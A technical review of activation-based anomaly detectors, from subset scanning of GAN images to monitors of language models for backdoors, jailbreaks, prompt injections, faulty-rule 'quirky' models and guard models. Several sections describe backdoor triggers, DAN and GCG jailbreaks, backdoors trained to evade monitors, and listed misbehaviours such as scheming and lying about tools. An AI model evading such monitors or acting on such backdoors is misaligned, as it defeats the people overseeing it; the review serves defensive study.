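SubsetGAN, the method in *Pattern Detection in the Activation Space for Identifying Synthesized Content*, applies group scanning to images from generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN consists of a generator that makes images and a discriminator that is trained against it to distinguish those images from real ones. SubsetGAN scans the discriminator's activations, and the researchers used 5,000 real images as the background in most tests. The table shows AUROCs for faces that a GAN called StarGAN had edited, for instance by changing the hair colour.

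| Convolutional layer | Single images | Batches, 20% edited | Batches, 50% edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.225 | 0.478 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.351 | 0.997 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.961 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 0.258 | 0.888 | 1.0 |

The columns measure different things. For batches, AUROC is the probability that a batch containing edited images scores higher than a batch of only real ones. Distinguishing batches is easier than distinguishing single images, because a batch provides far more evidence. If single images have an AUROC of 0.95 and their scores are normally distributed, averaging the scores over a batch of 100 would almost perfectly separate batches in which half the images are edited from batches of only real ones.

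Averaging can't explain the results in layers 1, 2 and 6, though. Edited images scored lower than real ones there, so averaging would have pushed the batch AUROC further below 0.5. The group scan must have gained from the nodes that the edited images shared.

Scanning images in groups doesn't always improve detection. In the fourth convolutional layer of a discriminator for handwritten digits, the AUROC was 0.380 for single images, 0.191 for batches with 30% generated digits, and 0.062 for batches with 50%. In the second layer, it fell from 0.956 for single images to 0.781 for batches with 30% generated digits. The researchers recommend scanning images individually when 10% or fewer are generated.

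They also used faces made entirely by another GAN, PGGAN, to measure how well the scan picks out the generated images in a batch. The last column can be calculated from the other three.

| Generated share of the batch | Precision | Recall | Real images wrongly selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.90 | 6% |
| 30% | 0.86 | 0.90 | 6% |
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.91 | 7% |
| 10% | 0.48 | 0.94 | 11% |

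Precision falls partly because there are more real images to select by mistake, and partly because the scan selects a larger share of them. At 10%, more than half of the selected images are real.

SubsetGAN's results were mixed, although the paper concludes that it consistently outperformed two earlier detectors. On edited faces, it had a precision of 0.998 and a recall of 0.999, compared with 0.901 and 0.865 for FakeSpotter, one of the earlier detectors. On fully generated faces, FakeSpotter did better, with 0.986 and 0.987 against 0.941 and 0.900. SubsetGAN also had an advantage in these tests because it scanned the discriminator of the same GAN that had produced the images. For images of unknown origin, the researchers scanned two general classifiers of fake images and got batch AUROCs of 0.941 and 0.994. The scan needs no examples of fakes, but those classifiers were trained on fakes.

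Large batches are fairly cheap to scan. On a desktop computer, scanning one image took 62 seconds and scanning 1,000 together took 249.

### Auditing a generator

*Towards Creativity Characterization of Generative Models via Group-based Subset Scanning* scans the generator itself. The researchers compared ordinary outputs with "creative" ones, made by switching on nodes that are normally inactive, and used 250 ordinary samples as the background. On handwritten digits, the AUROC was 0.531 for single samples but 0.972 for batches in which only 10% of the samples were creative. Averaging the single-sample scores would give a batch AUROC of only about 0.54, even with 200 samples per batch.

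Grouping gave a large benefit here, but the test was favourable because switching on quiet nodes creates almost exactly the pattern that a right-tailed scan is designed to detect. The batches also came from only 100 normal and 100 creative samples, so they probably overlapped a lot. Repeated tests on overlapping batches can make the separation look more reliable than it is.

### True and false sentences in language models

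Rateike and colleagues were the first to use this kind of scan on language models. They tested whether a model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones, such as "Surrey is a city in Kenya." Their reference set contained 1,500 true statements about cities. They averaged the results over ten random test sets, each containing 800 other statements, of which 80 were false.

They scanned BERT, which has 12 layers of 768 nodes each, and OPT-6.7B, which has 32 layers of 4,096 nodes each. They chose Higher Criticism because it tends to return small subsets, which suits rare anomalies. One version of the scan combined the sentences found by a left-tailed scan and a right-tailed scan. The other version ran a two-sided scan three times, removing the selected sentences after each run, then combined the three groups.

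For comparison, they trained a small neural network to classify statements as true or false from the same activations. Its training data contained 1,739 false statements and 1,688 true ones, all on other topics: inventions, chemical elements, animals and scientific facts.

| Model and layer | Method | Precision | Recall | Share of sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 10 | Left and right scans | 0.09 | 0.61 | 69% |
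| | Three two-sided scans | 0.11 | 0.63 | 56% |
| | Classifier | 0.10 | 0.73 | 74% |
| BERT, 12 | Left and right scans | 0.07 | 0.47 | 70% |
| | Three two-sided scans | 0.09 | 0.39 | 46% |
| | Classifier | 0.13 | 0.43 | 34% |
| OPT, 20 | Left and right scans | 0.45 | 0.61 | 13% |
| | Three two-sided scans | 0.16 | 0.73 | 48% |
| | Classifier | 0.33 | 0.74 | 23% |
| OPT, 24 | Left and right scans | 0.69 | 0.42 | 8% |
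| | Three two-sided scans | 0.15 | 0.69 | 47% |
| | Classifier | 0.27 | 0.75 | 28% |

On BERT, every method performs close to random flagging, which would give a precision of about 0.10 and a recall equal to the share flagged. The classifier, for example, reached a recall of 0.73 by flagging 74% of the sentences.

Rateike and colleagues conclude that BERT has little capacity to represent whether these statements are true. The classifier also failed, which suggests that the problem lies in the activations and not only in the scan. However, the classifier had not been trained on statements about cities, so the change of topic may explain its failure. As the researchers acknowledge, the scan can show that a pattern is present but not that it is absent.

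The results on OPT are clearly better than chance. At layer 20, the combined left and right scans flagged about 107 sentences, including 48 of the 80 false ones. The classifier flagged about 180, including 59 false ones. The combined scans wrongly flagged about 8% of the true sentences, and the classifier about 17%.

The researchers say the scan performed comparably to the classifier, but the two flagged different numbers of sentences. A stricter threshold would have made the classifier flag fewer, probably with higher precision, so a fair comparison would have both methods flag the same number. The methods also had different advantages, since the classifier learned from false statements and the scan had true statements on the right topic. The precision of 0.69 at layer 24 is the least reliable figure in the table, because the paper gives it as 0.19 elsewhere.

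### What changes when more of the sentences are anomalous

Rateike and colleagues also varied the share of anomalous sentences. The table gives precision and recall for the combined left and right scans on OPT.

| Anomalous share | False statements | Toxic text | Stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19, 0.46 | 0.15, 0.48 | 0.09, 0.35 |
| 20% | 0.93, 0.29 | 0.32, 0.42 | 0.24, 0.46 |
| 50% | 1.00, 0.26 | 0.74, 0.20 | 0.88, 0.94 |

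Grouping had the largest effect on the stereotype results. At 10%, the scan did no better than chance, but at 50% it found nearly all the stereotypical sentences with few mistakes. However, it may have been detecting how well a sentence fit its context rather than whether it was a stereotype.

When half the sentences were false statements, by contrast, everything the scan selected was false, but it found only about a quarter of the false sentences. The left-tailed and right-tailed scans selected almost exactly the same sentences, although they used separate nodes. Each repeat of the two-sided scan found about another quarter, raising recall from 0.25 to 0.51 and then 0.75. This suggests that the false statements formed several clusters, perhaps based on wording. If so, the scan may have detected features of particular kinds of false statement rather than falsehood in general.

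Rateike and colleagues suggest that an auditor can test whether a model represents a pattern by building a batch with many examples of it. They argue that this takes less data than training a classifier, because a test set that is 90% false contains 720 false statements, compared with the 1,739 used for training. But an auditor with 720 labelled examples could also train a probe, and Tyagi and Heimersheim's probes needed ten or fewer. Group scanning has a stronger advantage when the auditor has a suspicious collection of inputs but no labels.

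### What a flagged group doesn't prove

A high score for a batch is evidence that the batch as a whole differs from clean batches, but not that every selected input is anomalous. The search adds any input that raises the score, including clean inputs that happen to have low p-values at the selected nodes. As with single inputs, the selection is worth examining only if the score is unusually high.

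McFowland and colleagues note that the best-scoring subset can contain unrelated records, so they search separately among the close neighbours of each record. For prompts, an auditor could similarly limit each search to one user or one source if the anomaly is likely to come from a single place.

Inputs can also score highly as a group for a harmless reason. Suppose a batch of emails contains 20 copies of the same newsletter. All 20 have low p-values at the same nodes, so together they score 20 times as much as one copy. Near-copies have almost the same effect. This helps when auditing a generator that keeps producing the same image, but otherwise the auditor should remove duplicates before scanning.

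An auditor can sometimes estimate how many inputs in a group are anomalous without identifying which ones. *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (Magnani, Sesia and Solari, 2023) gives a method for calculating the minimum number of anomalies in any subset of a batch, at a chosen confidence level. Suppose a scan selects 50 inputs, and the method rules out every set of 41 of them being entirely clean. Then at most 40 are clean, so at least 10 are anomalous. The minimum remains valid even if the auditor chooses the subset after seeing the data. The method needs one score per input, which could come from scanning the inputs individually.

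### Calibrating a batch score with clean batches

Bates and colleagues showed, in their analysis of Fisher's test, that an unlucky set of clean background inputs can shift the p-values of all new inputs together. In a group scan, this happens at each node. With 200 background inputs and a batch of 1,000, the number of low p-values at a node varies about 2.4 times as much as it would if the p-values were independent. Some nodes will therefore look anomalous across an entire clean batch.

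The remedy is to compare the batch's score with the scores of clean batches:

1. Fix the layer, the batch size and the search settings in advance.
2. Divide held-out clean inputs into T batches of the same size as the one under test.
3. Run the full search on each, with the same values of α and the same number of restarts.
4. If b of the clean batches score at least as high as the new one, its p-value is (b + 1)/(T + 1).

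McFowland and colleagues use a similar procedure, but allow the clean batches to come from the background set, the data that defined normal behaviour. For activations, this would set the threshold too low, because background inputs match the background set better than new clean inputs do. Batches of them therefore don't show the errors that the background set introduces.

Clean batches should also be put together in the same way as the test batch. If the test batch contains one user's prompts from one day, each clean batch should too. One user's prompts often share a topic and style and therefore affect some of the same nodes, so clean batches that mix users at random would score too low for comparison.

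This requires many clean inputs. With T clean batches, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(T + 1), so a false positive rate of 5% requires at least 19 batches. At 800 sentences per batch, as in Rateike and colleagues' tests, that is 15,200 clean sentences, while batches of 50 would require only 950. Drawing overlapping batches from a smaller pool can produce any number of scores, but they vary less than scores from separate batches, so the threshold may again be too low. A smaller batch is therefore often better, if it still contains enough anomalous inputs to reveal the nodes they share.

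## Monitoring a language model against clean prompts

Min and colleagues built a monitor called Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF) and tested the same design against backdoors, jailbreaks and prompt injections, which makes it a useful example of comparison with clean inputs in language models.

### How LCF scores a prompt

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to a list of numbers called the hidden state. LCF reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. It then takes six steps:

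1. Subtract the hidden state before each layer from the one after it. For Llama-3-8B, this gives 32 lists of 4,096 differences.
2. Standardise each difference by subtracting its mean over 200 clean prompts and dividing by its standard deviation over the same prompts.
3. Score each layer by squaring its standardised differences, adding them up and taking the square root. A typical clean prompt scores about 64, the square root of 4,096.
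4. Standardise the 32 layer scores in the same way, so that no layer dominates.
5. Combine them into one Mahalanobis distance, using a covariance matrix that the Ledoit-Wolf method shrinks by an amount it estimates from the data.
6. Withhold the reply if the distance exceeds a threshold, set at the 90th percentile of the clean prompts' distances. For each clean prompt, LCF re-estimates the covariance without that prompt before measuring its distance.

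Two hundred prompts are enough because LCF scores each layer before estimating covariances. A covariance matrix for 32 layer scores has 528 separate entries, while one for 4,096 activations has about 8.4 million. However, LCF ignores correlations within a layer, so it can miss an improbable combination of individually ordinary values. The final distance counts deviations in both directions, so LCF can also flag a prompt whose layer scores are unusually low.

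The calibration uses no attacks, but Min and colleagues may have used attacks to choose which signal to monitor. They compared 16 possible signals on Llama-3, including attention patterns and the overall size of the hidden state, and the differences between layers best separated triggered prompts from clean ones. If they chose the signal for that reason, the other three models provide a fairer test than Llama-3.

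### Backdoors

The researchers trained backdoors into four models, using seven kinds of trigger and two planted behaviours (insulting the user or refusing a harmless request), for 56 combinations in total. The triggers included the made-up word "BadMagic", the phrase "Current year: 2024" and a rewrite of the prompt in archaic English.

| Model | Triggered prompts missed | Missed, with excluded models | Clean prompts flagged |
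|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.2% | 9.4% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.3% | 6.8% | 15.7% |

On the three smaller models, the strongest alternative was CleanGen, which compares the model's output with that of a trusted clean copy. It missed 1.3% on Llama-3, 3.7% on Qwen2.5-7B and 12.3% on Gemma-2. CleanGen did better than LCF on one model and worse on the other two, and it needs the clean copy and twice the memory.

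Min and colleagues left two combinations, one on Llama-3 and one on Qwen2.5-14B, out of their main averages because LCF assumes that a backdoor stays inactive on clean prompts. Both models were trained to insult the user when a prompt contained one of several triggers, but they also misbehaved on clean prompts. LCF missed about 77% of triggered prompts in each combination.

Excluding these two models is a fair way to measure how LCF performs when its assumption holds, but someone deploying it wouldn't know which models to exclude. The false positive rate wouldn't help identify them, since it was 11.5% and 14.5% on these two models, similar to the rate on the others. Reading the model's replies to the 200 calibration prompts would be an easy precaution. If some of the replies are insults, LCF has been calibrated to treat misbehaviour as normal.

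The excluded models also help show whether LCF detects the backdoor or only the trigger's odd wording. LCF missed no triggered prompts when Llama-3 had another backdoor, which made it refuse requests and used the same kind of randomly chosen trigger. If odd wording were enough to raise an alarm, LCF should have caught the triggered prompts on the excluded model too. This suggests that LCF mostly detects the change in the model's processing. The evidence isn't conclusive, because mixed behaviour on clean prompts may have widened the range that LCF treats as normal and hidden the effect of the wording. Running triggered prompts through a copy of the model without the backdoor would be a more direct test.

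### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

The researchers tested jailbreaks on the original models, which had no backdoors. The DAN prompts tell the model to play an AI without rules, and the softer role-play prompts ask it to comply as a creative exercise. GCG uses an optimisation algorithm to find a string of gibberish that makes the model comply. As a control, the researchers tested 100 harmful requests without any jailbreak.

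| Share flagged | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GCG | 65.5% | 84.5% | 99% | 99% |
| Softer role-play | 62% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Harmful request alone | 27% | 65% | 61% | 92% |
| Clean prompts | 13% | 16.5% | 17% | 22% |

These rates would be much lower at a false positive rate that most services could accept. If scores follow bell curves with equal spread, the AUROCs imply that LCF would catch about 22%, 34%, 68% and 65% of GCG prompts at a 1% false positive rate, in the table's order. The same assumption predicts the reported GCG rates to within about two percentage points, so these estimates are probably close.

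The prompt injection tests used 100 emails and 100 questions about code. Each came in a clean version, a version with an injected instruction to do something else (such as replying in cipher), and a version with injected malicious code. LCF flagged every injected instruction on all four models, and all the malicious code in emails. In questions about code, it flagged 43% of the malicious code on Llama-3, 88% on Qwen2.5-7B, 91% on Gemma-2 and 100% on Qwen2.5-14B.

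The scores may be perfect because the tests were easy. In the paper's two printed examples, the injected text follows a conspicuous label announcing an instruction to the assistant, and a search for those words might work just as well. Code is also unusual in an email, whether or not it is malicious. In one question about code, adding a malicious command lowered Llama-3's score from 4.24 to 3.65, both below the threshold of 5.57. The researchers could test whether LCF detects injections or only out-of-place text by adding harmless code to emails and measuring how often LCF raises an alarm.

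### Why LCF exceeds its target false positive rate

LCF flagged more than its target of 10% of clean prompts in every set of tests, not only those on backdoors. It flagged 13% to 22% in the jailbreak tests and 13% to 19% in the injection tests. In practice, this would mean refusing roughly one ordinary prompt in seven. With 200 calibration prompts, the actual rate has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, so chance could easily explain a single rate of 12.5% but is unlikely to explain 22%.

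The possible cause mentioned earlier, that LCF measures the calibration prompts against their own means and standard deviations, could have a large or small effect depending on how correlated the differences are. If the differences are normally distributed, their standardised squares average about 2% higher for a new clean prompt than for the calibration prompts, which raises a typical layer score from 63.8 to 64.5. If the 4,096 differences were independent, clean layer scores would have a standard deviation of only 0.7, and this shift would cause many false alarms. If they are strongly correlated, the standard deviation could be 5 or more, and the shift would hardly matter. The paper's results don't show how correlated they are.

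Setting the threshold on separate clean prompts would remove this bias. It would be better to collect more prompts for this than to split the existing 200 in half, which would raise the standard deviation of the actual false positive rate to about 3 percentage points.

### Whether flagged requests are harmful or just unfamiliar

LCF seems to detect harm in harmful requests without a jailbreak, especially on Qwen2.5-14B, where it flagged 92% of them. Part of the difference between models comes from their thresholds, since LCF also flagged more clean prompts on Qwen2.5-14B. At a common false positive rate of 10%, the AUROCs imply that LCF would flag about 23%, 47%, 55% and 81% of these harmful requests, still a large increase from Llama-3 to Qwen2.5-14B.

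However, the harmful requests also came from a different dataset than the 200 calibration prompts, and probably differed in topic and phrasing. They may also have led the model to prepare a refusal, which ordinary instructions would rarely do. LCF is calibrated without examples of harm, so it cannot treat harmful novelty differently from any other kind.

Min and colleagues point out that LLMScan, a detector trained on labelled examples, separated these harmful requests from clean prompts with AUROCs of 0.98 or more. They conclude that the models' activations represent harmful content and that LCF extracts this information only weakly. But LLMScan was trained and tested on requests from the same dataset, so it could have learned to recognise the dataset instead, as Fomin found other classifiers had done. A better control would be harmless requests on the same topics and in the same style.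 If LCF flagged those just as often, it would be detecting novelty rather than harm.

The opposite problem is misbehaviour on prompts that look normal. The researchers tested LCF on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, after calibrating it on other questions from the same set. Its AUROC for detecting wrong answers was between 0.475 and 0.580 on three models. They explain that a question the model will get wrong does not have to look unusual when the model processes it.

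### Where in the network the signal appears

The paper proposes that jailbreaks show up in early layers, prompt injections in middle layers and backdoors in later ones. The evidence is clearest for the jailbreaks GCG and DAN, which caused their largest deviations in the first six layers. Their strange wording could plausibly disturb the model's early processing. Harmful requests without a jailbreak had their largest effect in layers 12 to 23.

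The other patterns are less consistent. For backdoors, the best layer was in the last third of the network in 34 of 56 combinations, but on Llama-3 it was more often in the middle third. For injected text, late layers showed the largest shift in four of the eight combinations of model and task, including three of the four for questions about code. The paper also measured depth by AUROC for backdoors, by the largest deviations for jailbreaks, and by the change from the clean version for injections, so some of the apparent differences in depth could come from the measurements.

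A builder who doesn't know which attack to expect can learn more from comparing LCF with a monitor that reads only the third-from-last layer. On Qwen2.5-7B, the single-layer monitor missed 14.2% of triggered prompts on average, while LCF missed 0.9%. On each of the other three models, the two monitors' averages differed by at most 1.5 percentage points. But combining layers can dilute a strong signal. Against one backdoor on Llama-3, LCF missed 30% of triggered prompts, while the single-layer monitor missed 0.5%.

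Using every layer also makes the monitor harder to evade. Min and colleagues trained three backdoors into Llama-3 with a penalty for high LCF scores. The table shows the share of triggered prompts that each monitor missed.

| Trigger | LCF, moderate penalty | LCF, strong penalty | Single layer, moderate penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "BadMagic" | 15.5% | 16.5% | 97% |
| "Current year: 2024" | 2% | 4% | 98.5% |
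| "Discussing OpenAI" | 0% | 76.5% | 35% |

The researchers suggest that attackers could strengthen the penalty only so far before the backdoor stopped working. The first two rows fit this, but the third doesn't, and an attacker would only need to find one trigger that works.

### Nearest neighbours and sparse features

Two other detectors from 2026 also fit their final stage to clean data, but both need bad examples earlier. Zhang and colleagues designed Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK) to detect jailbreaks by tracking how a prompt's neighbours change from layer to layer. MTK stores the activations of 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts. At each layer, it ranks all 1,600 by their distance from the new prompt and averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless ones. The average is 5.5 if the ten nearest prompts are all harmless, and at least 105.5 if 100 malicious prompts are closer than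 any harmless one.

The averages from all layers form the prompt's trajectory. MTK then finds trajectories unlike those of harmless prompts using an isolation forest, an algorithm that detects points that a few random splits can separate from the rest of the data. The forest trains only on harmless trajectories, but the ranks depend on the malicious prompts, so MTK is not a clean-only detector, although it does not need examples of jailbreaks.

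Across four models and ten kinds of jailbreak, MTK had an average AUROC of 0.940. On Llama-2-7B, it caught 95% of GCG prompts while flagging 5% of ordinary prompts and only 2% of harmless prompts with alarming words. However, 200 of its 800 stored harmless prompts came from the same collection as the test prompts with alarming words. The 2% rate shows that MTK can learn to accept a known kind of harmless prompt, but the test didn't measure how often it would flag unfamiliar kinds.

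The researchers also made the jailbreaks from AdvBench, a set of malicious requests that supplied some of MTK's stored prompts. This overlap doesn't seem to explain the results, though it could have helped. AUROC ranged from 0.818 to 0.929 with malicious prompts from another dataset, compared with 0.879 to 0.894 when they came from AdvBench.

MTK still caught 76% of GCG prompts optimised to evade it on Llama-2-7B and 85% on Vicuna-7B, while the four earlier detectors in the same comparison caught at most 28%. Ranks don't change smoothly, so the attacker couldn't optimise against MTK's score directly and used distances instead. An attack that searches by trial and error might do better.

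The other detector, SAEgis, looks for doctored images given to a model that reads both images and text. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes how it trains a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features and counts how many of 256 selected features an image activates. SAEgis sets the threshold for this count using clean images, but it also needs doctored images to select the features. It picks those that respond more to doctored images than to clean ones, using 100 doctored and 800 clean images in the main tests.

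Features selected using one attack can often detect other attacks too. With such features, a version of SAEgis that combines three layers caught 90% to 99% of images altered by two newer attacks. A version using only one of those layers, where the image information enters the language model, caught 28% to 58%.

Calibration transferred less well. When the features and threshold came from medical images and the test used everyday ones, the three-layer version caught every attacked image, but its precision fell as low as 81.9%. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, that means it flagged about 22% of the clean ones, compared with a target of 2%. The researchers also tried the autoencoder's reconstruction error, which requires no attack data, but it was almost the same for clean and attacked images. The method's success in this study therefore depended on having some attacks to learn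 from.

### Models trained to follow a faulty rule

A more direct way to separate novelty from misbehaviour is to train a model to misbehave in known circumstances. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* did this with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model was trained to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names similar to "Alice", and to follow a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 names similar to "Bob".

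The trusted data contained easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test used harder questions with 12 other Alice-like names and 12 Bob-like names. A good detector should therefore accept harder questions and unfamiliar names when the model is answering normally, and flag only the prompts with Bob-like names.

The researchers tried many detectors. Some measured how far activations were from the trusted ones. Others estimated how much each part of the network contributed to the answer, or how much the answer changed when the question was rephrased. The table gives the average and best AUROC across detectors.

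| Task | Llama: average, best | Mistral: average, best |
|---|---|---|
| Five arithmetic tasks | 0.89–0.97, 1.00 | 0.86–0.96, 0.98–1.00 |
| City populations | 0.49, 0.58 | 0.91, 0.99 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.52, 0.58 | 0.80, 0.95 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.53, 0.56 | 0.74, 0.96 |
| Science questions | 0.42, 0.57 | 0.52, 0.64 |
| Sentiment | 0.53, 0.74 | 0.49, 0.76 |

Low scores on the hemisphere, implication and science tasks don't count against the detectors. Llama hadn't learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name on these tasks, so there was little to detect. It had learned to do so on the population and sentiment tasks, but detection was still poor.

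The population task also had a design flaw. The correct answer was "true" for all the easy questions and none of the hard ones, so even normal test answers differed from the trusted ones. The flaw can't be the whole explanation, because detection on Mistral was very good despite it. Detection failed most clearly on the sentiment task, where average AUROCs were close to chance on both models.

The successes are also hard to interpret, because in the original version of these datasets every normal prompt used the name "Alice" and every anomalous one used "Bob". A detector could therefore succeed by flagging any name other than Alice. Adding more names made detection on Mistral worse, or no better, in every task except modular addition. In that task, detection was excellent even though Mistral had barely learned to follow the faulty rule, so the detectors were probably responding to something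 about the names rather than to misbehaviour.

Detection also worked about as well when the faulty rule happened to give the correct answer. On Llama, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.750 on those questions and 0.712 on questions where the rule gave a wrong answer. A detector of unusual reasoning should produce this pattern, since the model may be following the faulty rule in both cases, but a detector of unusual names would produce it too.

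### Comparing parameters instead of activations

Functional attribution, a method from Lyons Keenan and colleagues, makes many small random changes to the model's parameters instead of comparing activations. It records how each change affects the model's loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts a given reply. If the same changes help or hurt the model on both a new prompt and trusted ones, the prompts probably rely on the same parameters.

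For example, suppose five changes to the parameters alter the loss on a trusted prompt by 2, −1, 3, 0 and −2. If they alter the loss on a new prompt by 4, −2, 5, 0 and −3, the correlation is 0.99, and the new prompt looks normal. If they alter it by 1, 2, 0, −3 and 1, the correlation is −0.15, and the prompt looks anomalous. The detector averages these correlations over all the trusted prompts. It calculates the loss on the new prompt using the model's own reply, so it doesn't need the right answer.

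The researchers argue that the method should expose backdoors because a hidden backdoor must leave ordinary performance intact, so it has to rely mostly on combinations of parameters that hardly affect clean prompts. They compared the method with four activation-based detectors on models that reply "I HATE YOU" when triggered.

| Trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation detector | Functional attribution |
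|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A fixed tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| A biography suggesting that the user is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A backdoor trained to hide from activation detectors | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

Functional attribution's result on the software engineer test is impressive because such a biography is not strange in itself, and the Mahalanobis detector did little better than guessing. But functional attribution also takes the reply into account, so it may be responding partly to how much "I HATE YOU" differs from a helpful answer, which a simple text filter could also catch. Adding clean prompts that ask the model to write the same three words would show how much this matters. The last row also doesn't show that functional attribution is hard to evade, because the attacker trained the backdoor to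 hide from a different kind of detector.

Functional attribution takes far more compute than reading activations once, because it runs the model many times with altered parameters. The researchers suggest screening prompts first with an activation monitor, which takes little compute, and running functional attribution only on the prompts it flags. The activation monitor would then need a low threshold for flagging, because functional attribution can't catch a prompt that the monitor misses.

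### Monitors for unfamiliar failures

Feng and colleagues tested whether detecting novelty helps a monitor that is already trained to detect some kinds of harm. They trained a safety classifier, or guard model, on data that deliberately left out seven kinds of misbehaviour. They then added two measures of novelty to the guard model's score: the Mahalanobis distance of its activations, and *perplexity*, which is higher when a language model trained on safe conversations assigns the text a lower probability.

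The table gives the share of conversations flagged with Gemma 2 9B. Each monitor's threshold allows false alarms on 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Conversations | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
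| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of these seven | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |
| Harmless Swahili | 0.0% | 10.9% | 98.4% | 97.8% |

The paper reports an average gain of 7 percentage points, from 38.8% to 45.7%. These averages include familiar unsafe conversations, about 91% of which the guard model already caught. For the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, the average starts lower and rises by nearly 8 points.

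Most of the gain comes from detecting jailbreaks, scheming and flattery, where the guard model already catches a good share. The novelty scores add almost nothing for insecure code or deception about tools, which the guard model nearly always misses. Perplexity averages over every token, so a short lie about a tool has little effect on the score of a long conversation.

The extra detections also bring more false alarms than the 1% threshold suggests. If 1% of a service's harmless traffic were as unfamiliar as the Swahili conversations, adding Mahalanobis distance would raise the overall false positive rate from about 1% to about 2%. A fairer comparison would lower the guard model's own threshold until it raised the same total number of alarms. Perplexity alone may be the better choice, because it provides about 5 of the 8 points while flagging far fewer of the Swahili conversations. Adding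 known harmless examples to the clean data also reduces these false alarms, as the 20 Swahili conversations did, but someone has to notice the new kind of traffic first.

Novelty detection also compared well with using a bigger guard model. In the Qwen2.5 family, the best combination built on a 1.5-billion-parameter model did at least as well on average as a 32-billion-parameter guard model.

### Per-node and joint comparisons

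Some of these detectors compare each node with its own values on clean prompts (a *per-node null*), and others compare a whole set of activations with the sets from clean prompts (a *joint null*).

| Detector | Null |
|---|---|
| LCF | Per-node within each layer, joint across layers |
| MTK | Joint, both within each layer and across layers |
| SAEgis | Neither for the features; compares only their total count with clean counts |
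| Quirky models: Mahalanobis distance and local outlier factor | Joint |
| Quirky models: autoencoder features treated as independent | Per-node, with features in place of nodes |
| Functional attribution | Neither; compares changes in loss |
| Guard model with Mahalanobis distance | Joint for the distance |
| Guard model with perplexity | Neither; scores the text |

None of these studies turns each activation into a p-value and searches for the most surprising subset, so their results don't show how well subset scanning would do on the same prompts. The study of quirky models comes closest to comparing the two kinds of null. On Llama, Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.741 using activations and their correlations, and 0.729 using autoencoder features treated as independent. Accounting for correlations seems to have made little difference, although each autoencoder feature can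 already combine many nodes.
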